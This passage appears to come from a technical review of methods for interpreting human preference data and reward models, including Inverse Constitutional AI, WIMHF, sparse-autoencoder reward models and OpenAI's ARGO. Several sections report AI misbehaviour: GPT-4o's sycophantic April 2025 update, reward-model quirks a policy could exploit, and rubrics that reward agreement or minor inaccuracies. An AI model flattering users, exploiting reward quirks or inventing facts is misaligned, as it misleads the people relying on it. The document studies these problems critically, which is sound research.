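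The other parts mattered less consistently. Using one neutral prompt to generate rules cut agreement on the unaligned set to 62.8%, but barely changed it on AlpacaEval. Showing the model five pairs at a time raised AlpacaEval to 72.1% and lowered the unaligned set to 69.4%. Keeping duplicate rules raised AlpacaEval to 70.0% and lowered the orthogonal set to 80.0%. (The paper's text describes the effect of duplicates on the synthetic sets differently from its own table, which is the source of these figures.)

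### Checking datasets for biases

The rule-testing step is useful on its own for measuring how strongly a dataset favours a suspicious property. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate rules from 1,000 pairs and hand-picked the ones that looked like biases. They then used GPT-4o-mini to apply those rules to about 13,000 preferences: 648 from AlpacaEval, 5,115 from Chatbot Arena and 7,490 from PRISM.

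The table gives each rule's accuracy, which is how often it picks the winner where it applies, followed by its coverage.

| "Select the response that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52.2% at 80.4% | 57.1% at 97.1% | 57.7% at 96.9% |
| provides a numbered list format | 73.4% at 12.2% | 62.3% at 45.5% | 71.6% at 17.7% |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 58.6% at 10.8% | 57.1% at 11.4% | 49.1% at 31.2% |
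| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50.0% at 2.2% | 40.8% at 10.2% | 58.0% at 46.2% |
| is overly general and vague | 30.4% at 15.7% | 26.8% at 9.6% | 26.1% at 23.1% |

Accuracy is misleading without coverage. On PRISM, the numbered-list rule is more accurate than the length rule, at 71.6% against 57.7%, but it applies to far fewer pairs. Per 100 pairs, the numbered-list rule gets about 13 right and 5 wrong, while the length rule gets about 56 right and 41 wrong. The length rule therefore has the larger net effect, 15 pairs against 8. An accuracy well below 50% is also informative. The rule that favours the vaguer answer scores this low, which means that annotators usually reject that answer.

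The wording of a rule can also overstate the finding. "Overly lengthy" applied to 97% of the pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, but it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an overly long answer. GPT-4o-mini probably just chose the longer answer in each pair. If so, the result is evidence only that annotators tend to prefer longer answers.

These figures are correlations, so they don't show that annotators followed the rule. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a list without harmful rules doesn't prove the data has no harmful biases. The lists contained no direct evidence of social or cultural biases, but such biases may affect few pairs and have other explanations. Movva and colleagues later found more statistically significant preferences with a different method.

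### Other ways to produce the candidates

Kostolansky's thesis appeared in May 2024, at about the same time as the first version of the paper by Findeis and colleagues. His algorithm took the first two steps in the opposite order. It sorted the response pairs into clusters, in the hope that each would reflect one preference, and then asked GPT-4-Turbo to write rules for a cluster from ten of its pairs.

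He tried this on 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness half of a dataset published by Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI. GPT-3.5-Turbo applied each rule to 30 other pairs from the same cluster. Average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3%, depending on the type of clustering and embedding. One cluster reached 83.3%, which is not very surprising, because if all ten clusters in that run had a true accuracy of 67%, the best of ten samples of 30 would typically reach about 80% by luck.

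The clusters mostly grouped pairs by conversation topic, regardless of what the annotators had preferred. In a second experiment, Kostolansky relabelled 10,000 pairs, half according to a rule about harmlessness and half according to a rule about helpfulness. Nearly every cluster then contained about equal shares of the two. He concluded that the clustering approach had failed to extract a constitution, and suggested writing a rule for each pair first and then clustering the rules, which is what Findeis and colleagues did.

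In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) tried to improve the version by Findeis and colleagues, and found that many candidate rules were far too specific. One rule was that the judge should select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Later steps can discard such a rule but not rewrite it, and the random choice within a cluster can select it over a better one.

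The first version prompts for more general rules and picks the candidate rule nearest the centre of each cluster. The second version also generates the candidates differently. It computes the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, using separate embedding models for content, style and sentiment. It then clusters these differences and writes rules from groups of three similar pairs.

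| Labels | Test pairs | Irrelevant rules | Original algorithm | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, five known rules | 50 | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| UltraFeedback, clear differences only | 500 | 46.95% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Anthropic harmlessness data | 500 | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

The only sizeable gain is five percentage points on UltraFeedback, a dataset with numerical ratings for each response. Henneking and Beger kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five, so the preferences were unusually clear. On the synthetic data, a difference of two percentage points amounts to a single pair, and on the harmlessness data the three algorithms perform almost equally. Including the ratings in the prompt of the first version raised its UltraFeedback result to 76.8%, which suggests that datasets lose useful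 information when they record only which response was preferred.

The most useful addition may be the control column of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. On the harmlessness data, these rules scored only four points below the extracted ones, which makes the extracted rules' 60% less impressive than it would look alone.

They also gave the extracted rules to a chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, as instructions for writing its answers. They tested two lists, and with each one an automatic evaluator preferred the new answers to the model's normal ones 46.7% of the time, with a standard error of about five points. So a list that helps a judge recover labels does not necessarily help a model write better answers.

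### How the judge combines the rules

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Findeis co-wrote, examined how much depends on how the judge combines the rules. The team used six language models to extract lists of up to 30 rules from each of three datasets, AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They then applied each list in two ways. In one, a judge read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, a model voted on each rule separately, and a program counted the votes.

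The judge matched 64.5% of held-out labels and the vote count matched 60.7%, but the two picked the same response in only 73.4% of pairs. For about a quarter of the pairs, the same rules led to different choices depending on whether the judge or the vote count combined them. The judge may do better because it weighs the rules sensibly, or because it applies preferences that are not on the list. The comparison does not include a judge without the rules, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

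A decision tree fitted to the votes did even worse, at 58.0%. Trees represent vote counts poorly because they need a separate leaf for every decisive combination of votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that an exact majority over $d$ rules, where $d$ is odd, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves. For 29 rules that is 16,384 leaves, too many to read. A small tree can use only a few of the rules.

Poor rules caused part of the disagreement. In one run on AlpacaEval, the 30 selected rules averaged 88.0% accuracy on the training pairs and 59.4% on the test pairs. Half of them applied to about 2 or fewer of the 520 training pairs, so most would have failed the original 10% filter.

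Clifford and colleagues' revised algorithm, ICAI+, drops weak candidate rules early. It also shows the language model examples where a middling rule succeeded and failed, and asks for a better version. The rewritten rules often contain exceptions, such as preferring specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity". With these rules, the judge matched 65.5% of the labels and the vote count matched 64.6%. The two picked the same response in 78.4% of pairs. The list had become more explicit, but the judge's agreement with the labels rose by only one point.

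Different models can apply the same rule differently. When two models agreed that one of the original rules applied to a pair of responses, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time. But a single model given the same question twice gave the same answer only 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore due to each model's own inconsistency, and the rest to differences in how they interpret the rule.

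### Several lists can fit equally well

Findeis and colleagues expected that quite different lists of rules would often fit the same preference labels. They compare this to the "Rashomon effect" in statistics, where several different models predict equally well. Kostolansky had this problem when he relabelled his data using two rules, which often chose the same response. In those cases, the label didn't show which rule had produced it.

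On PRISM, Clifford and colleagues found that a list extracted with DeepSeek v3.1 matched 65.7% of the test labels and one extracted with GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%, but their rules differed. The DeepSeek list favoured responses that show understanding of the user's concern, discuss relationships or stay in character. The GPT-4o-mini list favoured responses that invite further discussion, avoid repetition or give practical advice about cash flow.

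The two lists can have equal agreement and still make different choices. Each is wrong on about 34% of the pairs, so they could choose differently on anywhere from 0% of the pairs, if they are wrong on the same ones, to about 68%, if their errors never overlap.

The two lists may also have tied because neither had much effect on the judgements. Several of the rules are so narrow that they can rarely have applied, including one about cleaning steps and another about meal descriptions. Each list also had its own judge, and both judges may have reached about 66% mainly through their own preferences. Clifford and colleagues chose this pair of lists because their scores matched, so it shows that such ties occur but not how common they are.

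## What's In My Human Feedback, which describes preference data with a sparse autoencoder

What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), by Movva and colleagues, starts by measuring how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, without using the labels. A language model then describes each difference, and a regression shows which differences predict the annotators' choices. Inverse Constitutional AI instead relies on a language model to guess why an annotator made each choice, so its list cannot include a reason that the model never proposes.

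"What's In My Human Feedback" applies its method, WIMHF, to seven datasets, including LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), PRISM, Reddit comments, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. It excludes maths, coding and other prompts with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. The results therefore cover only preferences in subjective conversation.

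### From two embeddings to 32 features

WIMHF compares two responses, such as a refusal (A) and a response that complies with the request (B), by subtracting B's embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, from A's. Much of what the responses have in common, such as their topic, cancels out. The resulting numbers reflect how the responses differ, but they are as unreadable as the embeddings.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates this difference as a combination of a few features. Its encoder computes 32 feature values from the difference and sets most of them to zero, and its decoder reconstructs the difference from the remaining values. Training reduces the reconstruction error. Because so few values are available for each pair, the features have to represent differences that recur across many pairs.

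The autoencoder keeps four features active per pair on average. The limit applies to a whole batch, so one pair may keep six features and another two. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the property and negative when response B does. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, but Movva and colleagues found that with that restriction, theirs learned many properties twice, once for each response.

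The researchers choose the number of features. Increasing it from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct features found in the Community Alignment dataset from 24 to 72. Across the datasets, however, the larger number produced more near-duplicates and did not improve predictions of the labels.

The embeddings cover only the responses, so a feature can represent "gives a short answer" but not "gives a short answer when the prompt asks for one". When Movva and colleagues added the prompt to predictions based on the full embeddings, the average AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, although on HH-RLHF it rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

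### Putting the features into words

For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with values in the top 5% and describes how response A differs from response B. It does this five times with different samples. GPT-5-mini then tests each description on 300 other pairs, marking a pair +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. WIMHF keeps the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

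On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. With the 32 embedding numbers that varied most in place of the autoencoder, 12.7 passed. With principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, 4.9 passed.

The test is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a description can pass while fitting its feature only loosely. The mean correlation was 0.33. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures a feature fully, and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values.

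One LMArena feature, described as "refuses user's request", was active in 16% of pairs, but an LLM judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the dataset. If the judge was right, at least 45% of the pairs in which the feature was active contained no explicit refusal.

### Working a feature through the regression

The last step estimates how each feature relates to the labels:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma \ell)}}$$

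Here $z$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the responses. Both are in standard deviations. The regression fits $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the labels, one feature at a time. Raising $z$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that the annotator chose A by $e^{\beta}$. (The paper has "log-odds" at this point, which must be a slip.)

Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret. They leave out pairs in which the feature is inactive, replace $z$ with 1 if A has more of the property and 0 if B does, and fit the regression again. The change in win rate is the difference between A's predicted chances of winning in the two cases. For refusals on LMArena, it is −31 percentage points.

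The paper does not give the coefficients behind this figure, but they can be approximated. The researchers randomly swapped the two responses in each pair, so a refusal should do equally well as A or B. For responses of equal length, $\alpha = 0.64$ and $\beta = -1.28$ meet this condition and reproduce the figure. If A is the refusal, $\alpha+\beta = -0.64$ and A wins with probability $1/(1+e^{0.64})$, or 34.5%. If B is the refusal, only $\alpha$ applies and A wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.64})$, or 65.5%. The 31 points are the gap between these two probabilities, so a refusal wins about a third of the time, not 19% (50 minus 31).

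The length term matters because refusals also tend to be short. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.3 and the refusal is one standard deviation shorter than the other response. Its chance of winning falls to $1/(1+e^{0.94})$, or 28%. The regression attributes the drop from 50% to 34.5% to the refusal and the remaining 6.5 points to its length. Without the length term, the estimate for refusals would include both effects.

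### How the 67% was calculated

Movva and colleagues predicted the labels from all the features together and compared the result with that of a fine-tuned reward model. The last column shows the share of the reward model's signal that the features captured.

| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of features | Share of signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
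| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

The published 67% is the average of the five percentages above it. Calculating the percentage from the average AUCs gives 65%, because this method puts more weight on the datasets where the reward model did well.

Neither average is a good guide to a particular dataset, because the features capture 93% of the reward model's signal on LMArena and less than a third of it on HH-RLHF. Much of the signal on HH-RLHF is lost before the autoencoder is applied, since the full embeddings reach an AUC of only 0.647. Movva and colleagues suggest that the reward model may be using information that depends on the prompt. Even on LMArena, the reward model's own AUC was only 0.716, so both it and the features mispredict many individual choices.

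### Checks against people and against Inverse Constitutional AI

Annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features 60.4% of the time, against 33.3% for random inactive features. The LLM judge had instructions to ignore direction in this comparison, so an annotator's praise for a discussion of AI counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The result is therefore evidence that the features cover subjects annotators cared about, but not that WIMHF correctly identified what they liked or disliked.

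Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team also rated the descriptions of 47 features that predicted preferences. By median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems fair, since a clear and useful-sounding description can still be wrong about the data.

They then compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten criteria from each method on each of five datasets. For each dataset, they regressed the labels on each method's ten criteria, controlling for length. 43 of WIMHF's 50 criteria were significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' criteria in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where 8 of its criteria and 4 of WIMHF's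 remained significant in the joint regression.

This way of counting favours lists with little overlap. It also gives no credit for a rule that only tracks length, though Inverse Constitutional AI can rank such a rule near the top. Movva and colleagues acknowledge other ways to compare the methods and suggest that the two methods may be complementary. WIMHF tends to find specific properties, while Inverse Constitutional AI produces broader ones, such as answering the question directly and with specifics.

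On LMArena, none of the ten criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI captured the annotators' preference for Markdown formatting or for unsafe responses. Findeis and colleagues had found a preference for numbered lists on the same platform, but only after picking that rule by hand from 400 candidates.

### The vote against refusals on LMArena

WIMHF found 22 features with usable descriptions on LMArena, and 7 of them significantly predicted the labels. These had the four largest effects:

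| Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs where active |
|---|---|---|
| refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21% | 22% |
| uses Markdown headings, lists or bold text | +19% | 45% |
| avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and descriptions | −14% | 9% |

A preference against refusals could be harmless if the refusals were unnecessary. Movva and colleagues therefore read the pairs with the largest values for the refusal feature. In these pairs, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content, which the annotators overwhelmingly chose. (In HH-RLHF, annotators tended to prefer the refusal.)

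The preference for sexual content remained when the researchers controlled for the refusal feature and when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so it was not simply a side effect of disliking refusals.

They next tested whether these labels affect a reward model by training one on the LMArena data, starting from Llama-3.2-3B. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%, so it tended to rate wrong answers above correct ones. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the largest refusal values and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the other questions stayed within the original margin of error.

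This is stronger evidence than the regression, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect on the reward model. The labels in these pairs were one cause of the reward model's unsafe choices. However, the experiment does not test the feature's description, since the researchers would have flipped the same 1,000 pairs whatever they had called the feature. An LLM judge told to look for refusals of toxic requests might also have found many of the same pairs.

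Flipping the 1,000 labels also affects LMArena's ranking of chat models, which uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings. After the flip, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 112.

### Looking inside a reward model

WIMHF describes the data and does not examine the internal workings of any reward model. Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a response). Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made an early attempt with two small language models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m.

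Riggs (2024) published a fuller study as a forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. It examined an open-source reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, using autoencoders at six layers with about 32,000 features each. To find the important ones, Riggs took the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, used a quick approximation to shortlist 300 features, then removed each of these from the activations and measured how the reward changed. This resembles an edit test, except that it changes the model's activations instead of the text.

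One feature activated on "I don't know". Removing the feature raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02, so the reward model had been penalising the phrase. WIMHF found a similar pattern in the HH-RLHF labels, where expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points.

Other features penalised web addresses so heavily that an answer with made-up addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. A reader of the post looked for the cause in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the chosen response in 199. The counts for "I don't know" were 230 and 165. The reward model could have learned both penalties from the labels, although the evidence is much weaker for "I don't know".

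The reward model also had preferences that are harder to trace to the data. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward. So did telling the user "you're right" and admitting a mistake, even when the original answer was correct. Riggs believed that the assistant never says "Thank you. No problem!" in HH-RLHF, but had not checked. If so, no description of the dataset could have listed this preference, but a policy could still find the phrase during training and exploit it.

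Removing the features usually closed only part of the reward gap, so other parts of the network must also have contributed. Features for famous names and films looked important, but Riggs could not use them to write prompts that changed the reward as expected. One commenter asked whether people could find the same quirks by reading high-scoring answers and testing small changes, as developers already do. The study did not make that comparison.

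### SARM, a reward model built from features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduced SARM, a reward model that uses sparse autoencoder features as part of its reward calculation.

They first train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it reads ordinary web text. They use only the last token of each sentence, where they expect to find information about the sentence as a whole. They then discard the later layers, freeze the encoder and attach a single weight to each feature. Training on preference data adjusts these weights and the layers below the encoder. The reward is

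$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is at the end of the response and $w_i$ is its weight. In one published example, a feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.000801 and a feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.000877. With invented activations of 500 and 300, the first would add 0.40 to the reward and the second would subtract 0.26.

As with the decision trees, the formula is the reward model's actual calculation, so it needs no fidelity test, but the feature descriptions do. GPT-4o writes each description after reading text that activates the feature, and rates the feature's consistency from the same text. WIMHF's test is stricter because it uses new pairs.

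Some of the published examples fit their descriptions poorly. The example text for "ethical considerations" includes "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not match concepts people care about and that some have unclear meanings.

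The readable structure did not make SARM less accurate. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the conventional reward model Skywork-Llama-8B and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. On the safety questions, SARM scored 91.3, about twice the score of the model that Movva and colleagues trained on relabelled LMArena data.

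Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety feature, which raised the rewards of good responses to safety questions and left most other rewards almost unchanged. Under the formula, changing a weight can affect only responses in which the feature is active, so the result is evidence that this feature is active mainly in the intended responses.

SARM's explanations are much longer than WIMHF's. In the published settings, its largest version has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which can contribute to a single score. Cutting the limit from 144 active features to 48 lowered a smaller version's RewardBench 2 score by only half a point, but even 48 features are a lot to read. *SparseRM* (2025) instead keeps only the features most closely linked to a preference. In its example about truthful answers, four of the top ten features directly concerned whether a statement was correct.

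### Why a feature's weight may not be its effect

In SARM, it is reasonable to read a feature's weight as its influence on the reward, because no layers come between the features and the score. In an ordinary reward model, later layers can amplify a feature or cancel it out.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured this problem in two public reward models, using about 695 pairs for each. The study compared how much each layer component appeared to contribute to the reward with how much the reward changed when that component was swapped between the preferred and rejected responses. The average rank correlation between the two measurements was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so a large apparent contribution did not predict a large effect. Nadaf tested layer components, not sparse features, but the same concern applies to a feature in the middle of a network. Removing the feature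 and measuring the change in reward, as Riggs did, is safer than reading its weight.

*SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to correct a reward model without retraining it. The method creates responses that differ in format or style, finds the features linked to those differences, and suppresses those features when the model scores new responses.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward model preferences that reverse when the wording changes. In one test, GPT-4o repeatedly replaced words with synonyms, focusing on the words that most affected the score, until the reward model preferred the worse answer. A classifier using sparse features detected these reversals much better than one using the raw activations. A rule about what a response says could not predict such a reversal, because the meaning of both answers stays the same.

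## ARGO, which searches for a rubric that reproduces a reward model

In March 2026, Sodhi and colleagues published Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), a method for summarising a reward model as a rubric. ARGO uses reinforcement learning to search for a rubric that makes an LLM judge make the same choices as the reward model. It needs only the reward model's scores, whereas the sparse autoencoders that Riggs used also needed internal activations. The team works at OpenAI and applied ARGO to the company's own reward models, which outsiders cannot normally inspect.

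### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already encountered problems with a reward signal based on user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

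OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

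The usual checks missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and launched the model because of the positive user results.

Sodhi and colleagues cite this episode as an example of what can happen when developers train on user preferences without examining them. A rubric for the thumbs-up signal might have shown that it rewarded agreement. The rubric would not have been enough to predict the outcome of the update, because the outcome depended on how several reward signals combined, and an ARGO rubric describes only one reward model.

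### The objective

ARGO starts with a set of prompts, each with two responses. For each pair, the reward model gives a probability that response A is better than response B. The judge, a reasoning model with the rubric in its instructions, gives a probability of its own. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average KL divergence between the two, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. If the reward model's probability for A is $p$ and the judge's is $q$, the divergence is

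$$\mathrm{KL} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. For a reward model at 0.8 and a judge at 0.6, the two terms are $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.230$ and $0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) = -0.139$, which add up to about 0.09 nats. The table gives the total for other judgements on the same pair.

| Judge's probability for A | Cost in nats | Same choice as the reward model? |
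|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.43 | yes |
| 0.80 | 0 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | yes |
| 0.51 | 0.18 | yes |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | no |

Agreement is the same for the first four rows, although 0.51 incurs twice the loss of 0.60. ARGO can therefore learn from the strength of the reward model's preferences, which Inverse Constitutional AI ignores. The rubric with the lowest loss does not always have the highest agreement, because a judge that is 99% sure of the right response incurs about twice the loss of one that leans very slightly towards the wrong response. Sodhi and colleagues report agreement, so their percentages do not directly measure what ARGO optimised.

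They also don't explain how they get a probability from the judge. One possibility is to ask it the same question several times. If it chose A in six out of ten runs, the probability of A would be 0.6.

### The four-step loop

The model that writes the rubrics is a language model, and it learns from how well each rubric works. Sodhi and colleagues call it the policy, but "rubric writer" avoids confusion with a chat model trained under a reward model. Each iteration has four steps:

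1. The rubric writer produces several candidate rubrics. Each typically contains a set of criteria, a description of each criterion and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and ARGO combines the results into one score for how closely the judge matches the reward model.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
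4. ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to reflect what worked and what didn't.

The reward model and the judge stay the same throughout.

Some of the criteria are very specific. One entry has the judge maintain the style if the user asked for "extreme examples", and another allows the word "pinned" as an obvious metaphor. The writer probably wouldn't have invented these without information about real conversations, so the feedback in the fourth step probably includes details of individual pairs. Such details would help the writer find unexpected criteria, but they would also let accidents of the training set into the rubric, as happened with the hot-sauce rule that Henneking and Beger found.

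Inverse Constitutional AI removes such accidents by testing every rule separately, but ARGO scores only whole rubrics. If a rubric has eight useful criteria and two irrelevant ones, the irrelevant ones stay as long as they do little harm to its score. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence for the whole rubric than for any one criterion. Researchers could delete one criterion at a time and measure the change in agreement, but Sodhi and colleagues do not report doing so.

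### From caps and overrides to simpler criteria

The rubrics are readable, so Sodhi and colleagues could follow how they changed during training. They divide one run of 1,000 steps into three phases, separated by two sharp rises in accuracy.

In the first 200 steps, the rubrics relied on "gates", which capped a response's score however good the rest of it was. A response with an invented reference could score no more than 3, and one that ignored the requested format or language no more than 4. A single misapplied gate could therefore reverse a comparison. For example, if the judge mistook a real reference for an invented one, a response that deserved a 9 would drop to 3 and lose to a mediocre response that scored 4.

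From step 200 to step 599, the rubrics mostly used weighted categories. One gave 30% of the weight to fulfilling the task, 20% to accuracy, 15% each to following instructions and conciseness, 10% to clarity, and 5% each to tone and safety. Separate rules adjusted the weights for creative or sensitive prompts.

In the last 400 steps, most gates and weights disappeared from the rubrics, which instead described what a good response looks like and left the judge to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues say the simpler scheme generalised better and was more accurate. That is plausible, but other parts of the rubrics were changing too. To isolate the effect, they could have removed the gates from an early rubric and retested it.

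The simpler rubrics are also less informative because they have no weights. A weight of 30% for the task and 20% for accuracy is a definite claim about how the reward model trades one against the other. Without weights, the judge weighs the criteria itself, and the rubric doesn't show how. Clifford and colleagues found with Inverse Constitutional AI that the way the rules are combined can change many of the choices.

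### Rubrics for general users and for experts

Sodhi and colleagues extracted rubrics from two reward models. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on those of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The table compares the published excerpts.

| | General users | Policy-aware experts |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Relevance and directness | The exact answer requested, with minimal extras |
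| Position of accuracy | Fourth of eight, after concrete deliverables | Second of six |
| Unrequested suggestions | Welcome when appropriate | Unwelcome if they overshadow the request |
| Missing information | A guess, if the user hints that speculation is fine | One targeted question instead of a guess |
| Safety | No separate criterion | A separate criterion, with a preference for refusals under 60 words |

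The general users' rubric also favours accepting the user's premise and confirming their view in a confident tone, which Sodhi and colleagues describe as mild sycophancy. The experts' rubric penalises false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

The most worrying line in the general users' rubric is that concrete deliverables are highly valued "even if minor inaccuracies". Suppose a user asks for five books on beekeeping. One response lists five titles but gets an author wrong, while the other correctly explains how to choose a book but names none. Many people would reasonably choose the list, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to favour such answers. A chat model that can name only four suitable books could then get a higher reward by inventing a fifth. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on such preferences could make hallucinations more common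 in ways that only a careful reader would notice.

This is a forecast, because they did not train a chat model on either reward model for the study. The published excerpt also gives no weights, so the claim that accuracy comes second to deliverables is based on that one line and the order of the criteria.

The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, which weakens the comparison between them. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics reflect both who the raters were and what they rated. For example, the experts' rubric has a criterion for remembering the user's earlier preferences. This could be because experts care more about continuity, or because their conversations were longer and contained more to remember. Scoring one shared set of pairs with both reward models, then extracting a rubric from each set of scores, would remove this uncertainty with little extra work.

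The experts' rubric also pairs each bias with a "correction strategy". For the bias against long menus of options, the correction is to prefer a direct answer. Entries like this may be there to correct the judge's own tendencies. If the judge already penalised invented facts as much as the reward model does, a line about them would not improve its score, so there would be no reason to include one. A different judge might therefore need a different rubric for the same reward model.

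### A preferred web page with broken buttons

Sodhi and colleagues also applied ARGO to a reward model trained on human raters' comparisons of how web pages looked. The rubrics gave the most weight to content quality, visual layout and typography, and less to usability and whether the page worked. In one published pair, the reward model preferred the page with the stronger layout even though some of that page's buttons were broken.

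The reward model was trained on appearance and, as expected, puts appearance first. This could still do damage if developers used it to train a model that builds websites, because that model would get little reward for making the buttons work. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a second reward model or another signal for functionality.

The example does not establish how much weight the reward model gives to broken buttons. The model may detect them but give them little weight, or it may be unable to detect them, for instance if its only input is a screenshot. To find out, a researcher could repair the buttons without changing the layout and score the page again.

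The weight on content quality is also odd, because Sodhi and colleagues describe the two pages in each pair as having the same content. Perhaps the pages shared a topic but differed in their text. If the content was literally the same, the rubric gives one of its largest weights to a criterion that cannot explain why one page scores higher than the other. This is a risk when only the rubric as a whole is scored.

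### How good is 76%?

The held-out accuracy of about 76% comes from rubrics for the general users' reward model. Sodhi and colleagues do not report the judge's accuracy without a rubric, so how much the rubrics increase agreement is unknown.

A good rubric can add very little to a judge's score. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge averaged 87.0 on three reward-model benchmarks without a rubric and 87.2 with learned rubrics. Two other methods of producing rubrics scored 78.5 and 68.1, well below the judge with no rubric. The judge was already strong on these benchmarks, which cover broad questions of quality, so a rubric may add more for a reward model with unusual preferences.

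Later rubrics worked better than earlier ones during ARGO's training, but the early gates may have made the judge worse than it would have been on its own. In that case, some of the improvement came from removing bad instructions. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the final rubric works better than an empty one, and that comparison is missing.

Rubrics trained on the users' own labels reached only about 64%, which Sodhi and colleagues attribute to noise in those labels. Other studies confirm that preference labels are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 58.6% (17 of 29) when their original preference was slight. The sample is small, but differences in taste between annotators cannot explain these changes, because each person's choices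 were compared with their own earlier ones.

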